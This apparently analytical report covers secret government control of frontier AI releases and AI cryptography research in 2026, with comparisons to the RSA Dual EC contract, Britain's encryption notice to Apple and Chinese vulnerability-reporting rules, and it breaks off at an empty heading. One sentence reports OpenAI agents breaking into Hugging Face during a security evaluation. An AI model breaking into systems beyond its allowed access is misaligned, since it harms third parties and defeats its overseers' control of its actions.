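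About 20 companies received GPT-5.6 on June 26. Altman told staff in a memo, quoted by The Decoder, that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) also reported that officials had approved the participants. Officials could probably veto names, whoever drew up the list. OpenAI understated their role when it publicly described the companies as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which sounds as though it had only sent officials a list.

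OpenAI was fairly open about the restriction itself. It disclosed the request and objected to making such a process "the long-term default". While CAISI tested the model, OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. Late on July 7, it announced a general release for July 9.

OpenAI said it had received a green light from government leaders (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*), but a White House official told Axios that "No such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with the government but did not say what they were.

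### The August framework

The framework required by Trump's order was ready in early August. Developers had seen a draft and sent back edits, but the White House did not let them scan or photograph the final version when it was presented. Axios reports that even participating companies are therefore working largely from memory. The companies at the briefing agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune.

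The contents are known only through people briefed at these meetings, who told Axios that the framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps to itself, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. It doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art". Open models, whose weights anyone can download, are exempt. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the text explicitly states that it places no restrictions on them once they are released.

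The exemption spares American open-model developers a review, and Chinese ones probably would not have volunteered anyway. But it is hard to justify on safety grounds alone. Anthropic could disable Fable within hours because it ran the model on servers it controlled or rented. Nobody can recall an open model after people have downloaded it, so testing a dangerous model before release is even more important if the model is open.

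The framework also has no process for companies to tell the public about real-world incidents caused by unreleased models. That gap was already obvious, because in July OpenAI agents undergoing a security evaluation had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Trump's order classifies the tests and the threshold, but not the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that a White House official, asked about this, replied that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Hiding test questions makes sense because a developer could train a model to do well on them, and detailed results might help attackers. These reasons are much weaker for hiding how long a review lasts or who can appeal. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a simple screen, based on computing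 power or capability, so developers would know whether a review applies to them. At present, Semafor reports, companies left out of the briefing may not volunteer because they know too little about what they would be joining.

The framework's text was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not determine which models it covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards, so a ban on sharing would remove a tester that American officials don't control. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework. The names of the trusted partners were also secret.

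### Whether this is licensing in practice

Under a licensing system, a company must get permission before releasing a product and faces a penalty if it doesn't. Critics with very different politics say the United States now has such a system for the most capable models. Conner makes the fullest case in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the liberal Center for American Progress. He argues that the action against Anthropic made every later request an implicit threat. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the more conservative Foundation for American Innovation, reaches the same conclusion and adds that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must do to qualify.

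The White House cites the order's disclaimer and insists that testing is voluntary. Some evidence supports this. OpenAI agreed to a request, no official is known to have threatened it with penalties, and the general release came two weeks later. Fortune notes that Google also gave the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model in July, with no public dispute.

But a request is only voluntary if a company can safely refuse it. Anthropic resisted one on June 12 and was threatened with criminal penalties by that evening. OpenAI received a request less than two weeks later. An administration official had also told Axios that anything at Mythos's level or above "would need to go through the administration". That is hard to reconcile with leaving release decisions entirely to companies, so the critics are right about models of that class.

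Companies and their customers would be better off with an actual licence in one respect, because licences normally come with published conditions and some protection against sudden withdrawal. Anthropic says it had the government's approval for Fable and lost the use of it in three days. Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop a permit system with no statute behind it. That may be true, but a company losing sales every day has good reason to negotiate instead of suing, and Anthropic's negotiations took 18 days.

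There is also a serious argument for letting officials act fast. If a jailbreak had exposed Mythos's full abilities, criminals could have used them within days, long before Congress could pass a law or an agency could finish a rule. Officials can reverse a mistaken withdrawal but not a successful attack on a bank or a hospital. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with judicial review. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, through a process set out in law.

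This argument supports a short emergency stop better than it supports what followed. Officials could have halted Fable on Friday and published their reasons and the conditions for its return the next week, leaving out technical details. A stop also has safety drawbacks, because Mythos's partners were using it to find and repair flaws in their own software. And officials reportedly demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible for any current model. If no company can meet a standard, officials can use it against whichever company they choose.

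### What a delay now tells outsiders

If a company that has promised to hold back dangerous models postpones a launch, outsiders might infer that its own tests found a problem and that it kept its word. After June 2026, a postponement could equally mean that government testers found the problem, that they hadn't finished testing, or that the company had fallen out with an official.

| Release in 2026 | Who restricted it | What the public learned about the reason |
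|---|---|---|
| Mythos, April | Anthropic, in coordination with security agencies | Anthropic said the model's hacking skills were too dangerous for general release |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 12 | The Commerce Department, by order | Anthropic's account, leaked letters and anonymous officials, who disagreed with one another |
| GPT-5.6, June 26 | OpenAI, at the White House's request | Security concerns, but not what the tests found or what OpenAI changed |

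Altman said publicly that OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6, so the company must have judged the model safe enough under its own Preparedness Framework. It then made "many changes" before the general release. If those changes fixed a serious danger, OpenAI's own testing had missed it, and its future assurances deserve less trust. If they only satisfied nervous officials, the delay is no evidence against OpenAI's tests. The company and the government have not published enough detail to show which explanation is right.

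Even a new safeguard is ambiguous. Anthropic maintains that the behaviour its extra classifier blocks was routine defensive work, though the classifier looks like a response to a dangerous flaw. If the company is right, it made Fable somewhat less useful to get it back on sale, with little gain in safety.

Outsiders also cannot treat a release as a sign of official approval. The public learned of CAISI's favourable view of Fable's safeguards from Anthropic, and the White House says it does not grant permission for releases. Officials can therefore hold a model back without having to vouch for it when it is released.

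A developer could remove some of this ambiguity by publishing a dated summary of its safety decision before government testing begins, then listing any later changes with the reason for each. That would separate the company's judgment from the state's without revealing a classified test. It is unclear whether a company in the scheme could do this. The order provides for nondisclosure requirements when the government gets access, and outsiders can't read the framework to find out whom those requirements bind.

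## Secret government requests about encryption: RSA Security, Apple and the AI companies

When officials delay a model, customers notice that it is late, but government interference with encryption can be much harder to detect. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. A weakened version looks and works much like a sound one, so users depend on what the company tells them. Governments have reportedly made private demands about encryption to RSA Security, Apple and, in 2026, the leading AI developers.

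### RSA Security and the $10 million contract

RSA Security was an American company that made BSAFE, an encryption toolkit that other companies built into their products. Encryption keys must be unpredictable, so the toolkit included several random-number generators. RSA says that in 2004 it made one of them, Dual EC DRBG, the default, which customers used unless they changed the setting. The generator came from the NSA, which both protects American systems and breaks foreign codes.

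Dual EC relied on two fixed numbers in its specification. Whoever picked them could have kept a matching secret that let them predict the generator's output, and therefore the keys made from it. In August 2007, a year after the federal standards body NIST approved the generator, two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed publicly that such a secret could exist, but they couldn't show that the NSA had it. Many cryptographers thought this hardly mattered because they assumed nobody would use such a slow generator.

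In September 2013, newspapers reported that documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden described the agency's efforts to weaken encryption standards. NIST advised against using Dual EC, and RSA told its customers to stop using it. On December 20, Joseph Menn of Reuters, citing two unnamed people familiar with the contract, reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the default. The sum was more than a third of what the relevant division had earned the previous year.

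RSA replied, "We categorically deny this allegation," describing the allegation as a claim that it had signed a secret contract to install a generator it *knew* to be flawed. It also denied ever intending to weaken its products. It did not deny having a contract or taking the money, and it said it never discusses the details of its work for customers. Both accounts could be true if RSA took the money believing that the NSA was improving its product. Some of Menn's sources thought the agency had misled the company.

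That explanation is more convincing for 2004 than for the six years after Shumow and Ferguson's talk, when RSA left the default in place. RSA said it had relied on NIST, which had not withdrawn its approval.

If the NSA paid when RSA chose the default, the contract stayed secret for about nine years. Outsiders found the possible weakness in the generator within three years, using only mathematics. They learned of the contract only after a huge leak drew reporters' attention to the generator and people were willing to talk.

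The design also created a risk that the NSA could not control. In 2015 the equipment maker Juniper Networks, which used the same generator with different fixed numbers, discovered unauthorised code in its firewalls. Researchers found that an intruder had replaced Juniper's numbers, apparently to read customers' traffic.

### Britain's order to Apple

Apple's Advanced Data Protection is an optional setting that encrypts most of a customer's iCloud data, including backups and photos, with keys that Apple doesn't hold. When the setting is on, Apple can truthfully tell the police that it can't hand over that data because, like Schelling's shopkeeper, it has given up the ability to concede.

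Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the home secretary serve a company with a "technical capability notice". The notice requires the company to maintain or build the means of complying with surveillance warrants, and can require it to remove encryption it has applied. A judicial commissioner must approve the notice, and officials still need a separate warrant to read anyone's data. The company may not disclose the notice's existence or contents without the home secretary's permission.

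In February 2025, Menn, by then at the Washington Post, reported that Apple had received such a notice the previous month, demanding access to encrypted iCloud data from customers anywhere in the world. Two weeks after the story, Apple stopped offering Advanced Data Protection to new users in Britain and said existing users would eventually have to turn it off. Apple didn't mention an order. It repeated that it had "never built a backdoor or master key" to any product and never would.

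Apple could instead have built the access and kept advertising the feature, secretly breaking its promise to every customer who relied on it. British customers did lose real protection when Apple withdrew the feature, because Apple can read ordinary iCloud backups and must hand them over when served with a valid warrant. But they knew they had lost it, and customers elsewhere kept theirs. The withdrawal may not have satisfied the notice, since the reported demand covered the whole world.

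Apple also challenged the government at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. The Home Office wanted the existence of the case and the names of the parties kept secret. On April 7 the tribunal refused, calling a hearing with no public acknowledgement "a truly extraordinary step". The judges did not confirm that the notice existed. They later planned to hear the case on "assumed facts", meaning lawyers would argue as if the reported notice were real while the government declined to say whether it was.

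In August 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. Britain's second notice to Apple, like its first, stayed secret for about a month. The Financial Times reported on October 1 that Britain had served it in early September, this time seeking only British customers' data.

The dispute was unresolved when 2026 began. New British users still could not turn on Advanced Data Protection, the government would not confirm the second notice, and Apple could not lawfully confirm it. While the feature stays unavailable in Britain, customers can reasonably suspect that some demand remains in force, but they can't tell what it requires.

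British officials defend the secrecy by arguing that criminals would avoid any service they knew the police could read. This is a good reason to hide technical methods and the names of suspects, but a weaker one for not telling millions of law-abiding customers that a company may no longer be able to keep its promise to them.

A formal order like this one has advantages over RSA's contract. It rests on a statute, a judicial commissioner has to approve it, and a tribunal can review it, so somebody outside the ministry has a record to examine. The public can see none of that record, and in one respect the order was more secret than an informal request. OpenAI could announce that the White House had asked it to limit GPT-5.6, but Apple would have broken the law by announcing Britain's order.

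### How companies signal a gag order

A company under a gag order can still hint at a secret demand by dropping its "warrant canary", a regular statement that it has never received a demand of that kind. Apple's first transparency report, in November 2013, said the company had never received an order under section 215 of the Patriot Act, an American law that then allowed secret demands for business records. Apple left this statement out of later reports. Many readers concluded that it had received an order, but the Justice Department had meanwhile changed the rules on what companies could report, which might explain the omission.

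Closing a service signals a secret government request more clearly, but does the company much more harm. Lavabit, an encrypted email provider that Snowden had used, shut down in August 2013, and its owner, Ladar Levison, told customers that he could not legally explain why. Apple sent a similar signal with a less drastic step when it withdrew a single feature in one country.

Other companies that have not received an order can help by saying so. After the Apple story broke, Senator Ron Wyden's office asked other American companies about British notices. Meta replied that it had not received an order like the one reported. Google at first told the office only that the law would forbid it to disclose a notice. Months later, it told reporters that it had not received one. If every company without a notice says so promptly, a company that refuses to answer reveals that it has one.

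This works only if companies do not lie. A gag order generally requires silence, not a false denial, and a listed company that lied about its products could face lawsuits from investors and customers. Companies are more likely to deny something narrower than the allegation, as RSA did, so readers need to compare the denial with the allegation word by word.

AI companies could publish canaries about informal pressure too. A developer might state every quarter that no official has asked it to withhold a test result. An informal request doesn't impose a gag by itself, so the developer could often go further and describe the request, unless the information is classified or it has signed a nondisclosure agreement. Otherwise, it would stay silent mainly for fear of angering the officials who asked.

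### What the NSA asked of the AI companies

In July 2026, Anthropic was still publishing this kind of research openly. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that the company's researchers had found with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other was a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

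VandeHei (2026) reported for Axios, in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, that private conversations with the government began the same summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause.

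Outsiders had little information. On November 28 the mathematician John D. Cook mentioned speculation that AI companies were withholding results too dangerous to publish, and gave a reason to doubt it (Cook 2026, *Cryptography in the Age of AI*). The speculation proved right within a week. On December 2 the NSA urged operators of national security systems to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, which uses mathematics that quantum computers are not expected to break. The agency explained in its notice that frontier companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use (quoted in Tsai 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Officials saw no immediate threat (Otto 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that it had been "briefed on something" but could not yet give all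 the details.

The request became public through press reports. According to *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026), The Information reported that OpenAI had kept its AI away from code-breaking mathematics, and the New York Times then reported on December 3 that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research. The agency also wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinates closely with it, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026).

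In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models, had promptly told the government, and had consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". The companies are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. The statement doesn't mention a pause.

The next day, Reuters published the most detailed story, which Geo News reprinted as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). The story relies on two unnamed people for nearly all of its new claims.

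| Claim | Who makes it | On the record? |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers testing unreleased models found weaknesses in encryption now in use, and the companies told the government | Anthropic and OpenAI, and the NSA in general terms | Yes |
| The two companies are restricting access to the findings and withholding their methods | Anthropic and OpenAI | Yes |
| The NSA asked for a pause | Unnamed sources, in several news reports | No |
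| Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all paused | Two unnamed people, in Geo News; VandeHei found it unclear whether every company did | No |
| The NSA may require security clearances and a first look at significant findings | The same two people | No |
| The administration has rejected or pulled back several AI models | VandeHei, who names neither the models nor a source | No |

The pause very probably happened, although nobody has officially confirmed it. Three news organisations reported it from their own sources. Anthropic and OpenAI could have denied it in one sentence on December 5, two days after the New York Times story, but they didn't. Sam Altman came close to confirming it the next day when, according to Geo News, he told a podcast that the government was right to decide who sees such research and when. Whether Google paused is less certain, because that claim rests on the two people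 who spoke to Reuters.

By their account, Anthropic had been holding back since October and Google since November. Anthropic's pause therefore stayed secret for roughly two months, and the conversations behind it for somewhat longer. An outsider who followed Anthropic's publications would have suspected nothing, because the company released new findings on lattices, a branch of mathematics used in post-quantum encryption, as late as November 30. It may have finished that work before October, or the request may not have covered it.

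### Clearances and a first look for the NSA

The proposed rules would go further than a pause. People in the AI industry might need a US security clearance for sensitive cryptography work, and the NSA might see any significant code-breaking result first. A third proposal would limit how far commercial users can use AI to search for weaknesses. The NSA has shown the proposals to the companies, but Reuters could not establish whether they would be binding, how widely they would apply or who would enforce them. A clearance requirement would be the strictest American control on cryptography since the 1990s, when the government tried and failed to restrict many advanced encryption programs.

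Anthropic and OpenAI have already announced something like the third proposal, saying they were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They presented this as their own decision, and it may have been, since they would want to keep their models from helping criminals break encryption anyway. Outsiders can't tell whether the NSA's proposal influenced the decision.

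The clearance rule would affect staff most. AI companies employ many foreign researchers, who would need exemptions or have to leave the work to Americans. One of the two people told Reuters that some non-American cryptographers could have their own work classified and be forbidden to read it. Both said researchers are already frustrated by the pause. Researchers with clearances who disagreed would also risk prosecution if they explained why in public.

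Giving the NSA the first look has a safety benefit, because the agency can judge how serious a weakness is and warn the operators of vulnerable systems. But the NSA also breaks codes, so it might prefer to leave a useful weakness unfixed. China's rules on reporting software flaws raise the same concern, because they give the government early knowledge of those flaws. In this case the NSA told people to replace the affected encryption, which an agency that only wanted to exploit the flaw wouldn't do. Still, the public can't tell how long the NSA waited before issuing the warning, because the companies are withholding the dates of their discoveries.

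### Whether to slow the research

Secrecy about the methods is easy to defend. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later, and a published attack would help them decrypt that data before everyone could switch. Switching takes a long time even for well-funded companies. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish moving their own systems several years from now, but under their faster schedule they will finish in the first half of 2027.

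Unlike secrecy, a pause protects against theft, because nobody can steal a result that a company hasn't yet found. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. That fear is reasonable, since outsiders cannot inspect the companies' security.

In an older case, too, secrecy probably protected users, although they had no way of knowing that. In 1974, IBM researchers working on the DES cipher discovered a powerful method of attack, now called differential cryptanalysis. They designed the cipher to resist it and, after discussions with the NSA, kept the method secret. Academics rediscovered it only around 1990. Until then, many outsiders suspected that the NSA had sabotaged the parts of the cipher that IBM had in fact strengthened.

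Shafi Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) distinguishes secrecy from slowing down. Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, supports careful disclosure and close coordination with security agencies. But she argues that people trust modern encryption because experts have spent decades openly trying to break it, and that mathematical discoveries will not stay inside one country or a few companies. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in people trusting encryption, though her argument doesn't depend on that interest.

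Her view has some historical support. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British agency GCHQ, secretly invented a form of public-key encryption in 1973. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman independently invented it in 1977, published it, and later founded RSA Security. GCHQ's secrecy kept the idea from the world for only four years, and AI will probably shorten such gaps. One of the people who spoke to Reuters pointed to estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones, and said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months. By those figures, Anthropic has given up most of its lead in this work, assuming that Chinese companies are also pursuing it and are about as far behind in it as they are overall.

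The pause may also prevent the companies from testing the replacements for current encryption. The NSA wants everyone to adopt post-quantum encryption. HAWK was a post-quantum scheme, and Anthropic's researchers weakened it before any production system used it, which is the best time to find a flaw. If the companies stop looking, governments and businesses could spend years moving to algorithms that have not been tested with the strongest available models. Officials could avoid this by letting work on the replacements continue under tight security and pausing only research into attacks on systems in use. The small team the NSA reportedly proposed might allow that, but nobody has published its remit.

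Anthropic and OpenAI seem to agree with Goldwasser. In their statement they cited her point that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries, and they called testing for weaknesses early "best practice in cryptography". Emphasising these points is odd for companies that are apparently complying with a pause, and may be as close as they felt they could come to objecting publicly.

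In the statement, the companies also say they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release, a safety promise that the pause may affect. If the NSA asked them to stop only open-ended research, they can still keep that promise. But if the request also covers these tests, they could be releasing models without knowing how well the models break codes, and the safety reports might not mention the missing tests.

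### Reported NSA review of unreleased models

The most far-reaching claim in VandeHei's article is that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them down, "like a secret regulatory regime". He adds that "the administration" has rejected or pulled back several models, but he doesn't specify the NSA.

The evidence for this is thin, because the article doesn't give a number, a date or a company. "Several" may include public cases, such as Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6. It may also include models that no outsider has heard of, since a developer can abandon an unannounced model without explaining why. VandeHei had unusual access to people in Washington and San Francisco, and he approves of the NSA's involvement, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate it into a scandal. But he may have heard mainly from people who wanted the arrangement to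 look responsible.

If the claim is true, it contradicts the White House's statement in July that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies". It would also mean that the review under the unpublished release framework is less voluntary than its label suggests. The reviews could still be useful, since a rejection might have stopped a dangerous release. VandeHei thinks the NSA is the only federal agency with the staff and skill to test the strongest models for hacking and code-breaking.

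However, the developer's own safety policy would be harder to assess. Outsiders knew that officials had intervened over GPT-5.6, but if the NSA secretly rejected a model that had passed the company's own tests, outsiders would not know about the disagreement. They would see only the models that both the company and the NSA had accepted, so the company's safety record might look better than its judgment deserved.

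## How Chinese companies report bad news under party and state pressure

Since 2021, China has required a company that finds a software flaw in its own product to tell the industry ministry within two days. The NSA has reportedly proposed a similar rule for American AI companies, which would show it significant code-breaking results before anyone else. Chinese officials also have several ways to influence what a company tells everyone else, so a Chinese company may have to report bad news to the state within days or hours, yet have good reasons never to tell the public.

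### Four channels into private companies

The Chinese Communist Party's constitution calls for a party organisation in any workplace with at least three party members, and company law requires companies to support its activities. In a state-owned company, the party committee discusses major decisions before the board does. In a private company, the committee usually has no formal veto and spends much of its time on recruitment and political study, but managers may find it hard to ignore. In April 2018 the broadcasting regulator shut down a joke-sharing app owned by ByteDance. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, publicly apologised and promised to strengthen "party building" and increase the number of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000.

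A special management share gives the state formal rights for very little money. In 2020 a state-backed investor paid about 10.7 million yuan, roughly $1.5 million, for 1% of the main Chinese operating company of the social media platform Weibo. The investor could appoint one of the three directors and veto some decisions about content and future financing. Outsiders know these terms because Weibo, whose shares trade in New York, described them in its filings there.

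At a regulatory interview, officials summon executives and tell them what to correct. On November 2, 2020, four financial regulators held such an interview with Jack Ma, who controlled the payments company Ant Group, and two Ant executives. The regulators' public notice was one sentence long and didn't say what they had discussed. The next day the Shanghai stock exchange cited the interview when it suspended Ant's share sale, which would have raised about $34 billion.

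Officials can also withhold a licence without explaining why. Tencent ran a mobile version of the shooting game PlayerUnknown's Battlegrounds in China for more than a year without permission to charge players. In May 2019 it closed the game and moved players to a licensed game that was very similar but had a patriotic theme.

Officials using these channels don't have to order anyone to hide bad news. A manager who depends on the same officials for next year's licence can guess that they would dislike an embarrassing announcement, and there would be no written record of that guess.

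### What ownership reveals about control

If a 1% shareholder can veto decisions, a list of shareholders is a poor guide to who controls a company. Milhaupt and Zheng (2015) argued more broadly in *Beyond Ownership* that large, successful Chinese companies look much alike whether they are private or state-owned. Both kinds dominate their markets, receive subsidies, stay close to officials and carry out state policy. Milhaupt and Zheng concluded that the state has more control over private companies than its shareholdings suggest, and less over state-owned ones.

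One account describes the relationship between Chinese companies and the state as "capture of the state", in which companies succeed by winning over officials and using public power for their own ends. *Party-state capitalism in China*, by Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai, describes a harsher relationship, in which the party now puts its own political survival ahead of economic development, uses its power to discipline private business, and expects entrepreneurs and foreign companies to follow the party line. An earlier version of the argument, Rithmire's *Party-State Capitalism in China* (2020), also describes how the party-state has encroached on markets and how state and private interests have blended.

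The two accounts imply different responses to bad news. A company that has captured its local officials shares their interest in hiding a scandal from both Beijing and the public, but one that fears discipline has a strong reason to tell Beijing before somebody else does. In both cases, the company has little reason to tell the public.

Party discipline also affects how foreigners judge a company's promises. Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai (2022), in *China's Political Economy and International Backlash*, argue that the party's changing approach to the economy set off a spiral of mutual suspicion with the United States and its allies, much of it focused on individual companies. A private company can't easily end that suspicion by showing that the state owns none of its shares.

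### Companies that bargain, delay and evade

Chinese companies sometimes resist. In January 2015 the market regulator published a report accusing Alibaba, the country's largest online retailer, of tolerating fake goods and other illegal trade on its sites. Alibaba accused a senior official of misconduct and said it would file a formal complaint. Within days the regulator withdrew the report, saying that it was only the minutes of a meeting and had no legal force.

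The report also revealed that officials had raised these problems with Alibaba at a meeting in July 2014, two months before it sold shares in New York, and had kept the meeting quiet to avoid disrupting the sale. American investors sued Alibaba for not telling them about the meeting, and the company settled in 2019 for $250 million without admitting wrongdoing.

The ride-hailing company Didi went ahead with its New York share sale in June 2021, although China's internet regulator had reportedly urged it to wait. Two days after trading began, the regulator opened a cybersecurity review and soon ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. In 2022 Didi left the New York exchange and paid a fine of about $1.2 billion.

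These cases fit the change that Pearson and colleagues describe, though two cases can't establish a trend. They also suggest that resistance depends on how badly officials want something. Alibaba was contesting an embarrassing report from one agency, while Didi had ignored a warning about national security.

### Bad news and the political calendar

*Political Incentives to Suppress Negative Information* (Piotroski, Wong and Zhang, 2015) tests whether companies routinely withhold bad news for political reasons, which individual cases can't show. It uses the share prices of Chinese listed companies from 1993 to 2011, looking at the months around national party congresses and promotions of senior provincial politicians. Poor results at local companies can damage a politician's career, so politicians and the companies that depend on them have the most to lose from bad news just before these events.

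The researchers couldn't observe hidden news, so they looked for its effect on share prices. Suppose that each month for three months, a company has bad news that would lower its share price by 2%. If it reports each piece promptly, the price falls 2% three times. If it holds all three back until after a congress, the price falls almost 6% at once. Hoarding should produce fewer crashes than usual before the event and more afterwards. The study measured this partly through the skewness of a share's returns, which is negative when the extreme movements are mostly falls.

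Share prices followed that pattern, with crashes significantly less likely before the events and more likely afterwards. The effect was strongest in the three months before an event, among companies with closer political connections, and in provinces with more factional politics and cronyism. Newspapers also published significantly fewer articles about the affected companies before the events.

This is fairly good evidence that politics affects when bad news comes out. Companies' troubles have no obvious reason to follow the party's calendar, and the link with political connections is what one would expect if politics were the cause. But officials might have helped local companies with loans or contracts before a political event and stopped afterwards, which would produce a similar pattern without any hiding. The drop in newspaper coverage makes hiding more likely, although newspapers also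 write less when less goes wrong. The evidence from promotions is stronger than the evidence from party congresses, because promotions happened on different dates in different provinces, while the congress met only three times in those years, in 1997, 2002 and 2007.

Even if hidden bad news explains the pattern, the prices don't show who hid it. A company might have delayed an announcement, or an editor might have dropped a story. But the prices do suggest that investors didn't realize bad news was being withheld. If they had treated a quiet month before a congress as a warning, prices would have fallen then and crashed less later.

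Newspaper censorship probably accounts for some of the silence. *Protecting the Giant Pandas*, a study of Chinese newspapers, found that the authorities restrict reports of "tunnelling", in which controlling shareholders siphon money out of a company. The authorities protect state-owned companies, large employers and large taxpayers, so a private company can gain the same protection by growing. The study infers the censors' motives from which companies they protect, which is weaker evidence than an instruction would be. But censors can suppress only a scandal that someone has already uncovered, so in these cases somebody in authority probably knew more than investors did.

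Other research suggests that political ties can improve a company's conduct. Managers of Chinese state-owned companies hold political ranks, much as officials do, and Chen, Kim and Li concluded that this ranking system reduces the risk of a share-price crash. Their finding may be compatible with that of Piotroski and colleagues, despite the apparent conflict, because part of the evidence for it comes from periods when neither managers nor local leaders were being promoted. A manager who hopes for a long political career may run a company carefully in ordinary years and still hide a problem in the months before a promotion. The finding also doesn't prove that ranks lowered the crash risk, since the state may give higher ranks to the managers of steadier companies.

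Political ties may also encourage organisations to comply with published rules. *Channeling and dampening*, a study of Chinese non-profits, suggests that they may make mandatory disclosures to gain political legitimacy. Companies could have the same motive, though unlike non-profits they must also consider competitors and shareholders.

None of these studies isolates the effect of a party committee on disclosure, whistleblowing or compliance with safety rules. A committee might help managers hide a problem, or it might report the problem to officials whom the managers would rather not tell. Simply comparing companies with and without committees wouldn't isolate the effect, because larger companies are more likely to have committees, lawyers and compliance staff.

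### Alibaba Cloud and the Log4j flaw

Log4j is free software that records what happens inside other programs. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation, an American non-profit, and developers have built it into thousands of products. In November 2021 Chen Zhaojun, a security engineer at Alibaba's cloud business, found that an attacker could take over a computer just by getting Log4j to record a specially written line of text. American analysts later gave the flaw the highest possible severity score.

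The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, investigated the episode in 2022. Its chronology, with one entry from Chinese state media, shows who found out when.

| Date in 2021 | Who learned of the flaw, and how |
|---|---|
| November 24 | Apache, in an email from the Alibaba engineer |
| December 9 | The Chinese public, in a post by the security company BoundaryX |
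| December 9 | China's industry ministry, from a security monitoring body, according to Global Times |
| December 10 | Users worldwide, when Apache released its fix |
| December 13 | The industry ministry, in a call from Alibaba |

The board thought Alibaba's engineer had acted responsibly. Security researchers normally tell a product's maker about a flaw first and keep quiet until a fix is ready. The engineer also warned Apache when the flaw appeared on Chinese social media, so Apache released the fix early.

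Alibaba may nevertheless have broken a Chinese rule that had taken effect less than three months earlier. According to Duan and Xie (2021), in *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, a company that supplies a product must report any flaw in it to the industry ministry's platform within two days, and must tell the supplier of any faulty component. The rule only encourages other people who find a flaw to report it to the state, but it bars them from giving unpublished details to anyone overseas except the product's supplier.

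Alibaba was therefore free to tell Apache, and because it didn't make Log4j, it had no clear duty to tell the ministry. But the board noted that the two-day rule covered any Alibaba product that contained Log4j, and on that reading Alibaba was 17 days late. In *Sleight of hand*, a report for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Cary and Del Rosso (2023) cite coverage of Alibaba's punishment as support for their view that the rule also covers flaws in products a company merely uses.

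The punishment became public on December 22 through the 21st Century Business Herald, a Chinese newspaper, according to ZDNet's *Chinese regulators suspend Alibaba Cloud over failure to report Log4j vulnerability*. The ministry had suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months from a partnership for sharing information about cyber threats. South China Morning Post's *Apache Log4j bug* reported that the ministry itself published no statement. The Post, which Alibaba owns, described membership as a form of government recognition and said that losing it could hurt the business, though it was hard to estimate by how much.

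Under the published rule, a company would first receive a warning. If it refused to correct itself or caused serious harm, it faced a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, at most about $80,000 at the time. Alibaba would hardly have noticed that sum, but a suspension showed its government customers that officials were displeased. It also showed other companies that reporting everything was safest, whatever the text required. The 2021 rules remain in force, and Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) list them among China's current cybersecurity laws in *Cybersecurity 2026*.

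Officials gave foreigners a different account. When the American board asked about Log4j in July 2022, an attaché at the Chinese embassy read a ministry statement that called Alibaba's discovery and its report to the software's maintainers "worthy of recognition". The attaché refused to answer follow-up questions. The board also asked about a sanction but got no reply, so it could not verify the reason for one. The praise is compatible with a sanction, since the ministry could approve of the report to Apache and still punish Alibaba for its delay in reporting to the ministry. But a Chinese engineer who read only the headlines might conclude that telling foreigners first was the offence, and the board feared that this would discourage others from reporting flaws responsibly.

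### Who receives the reports

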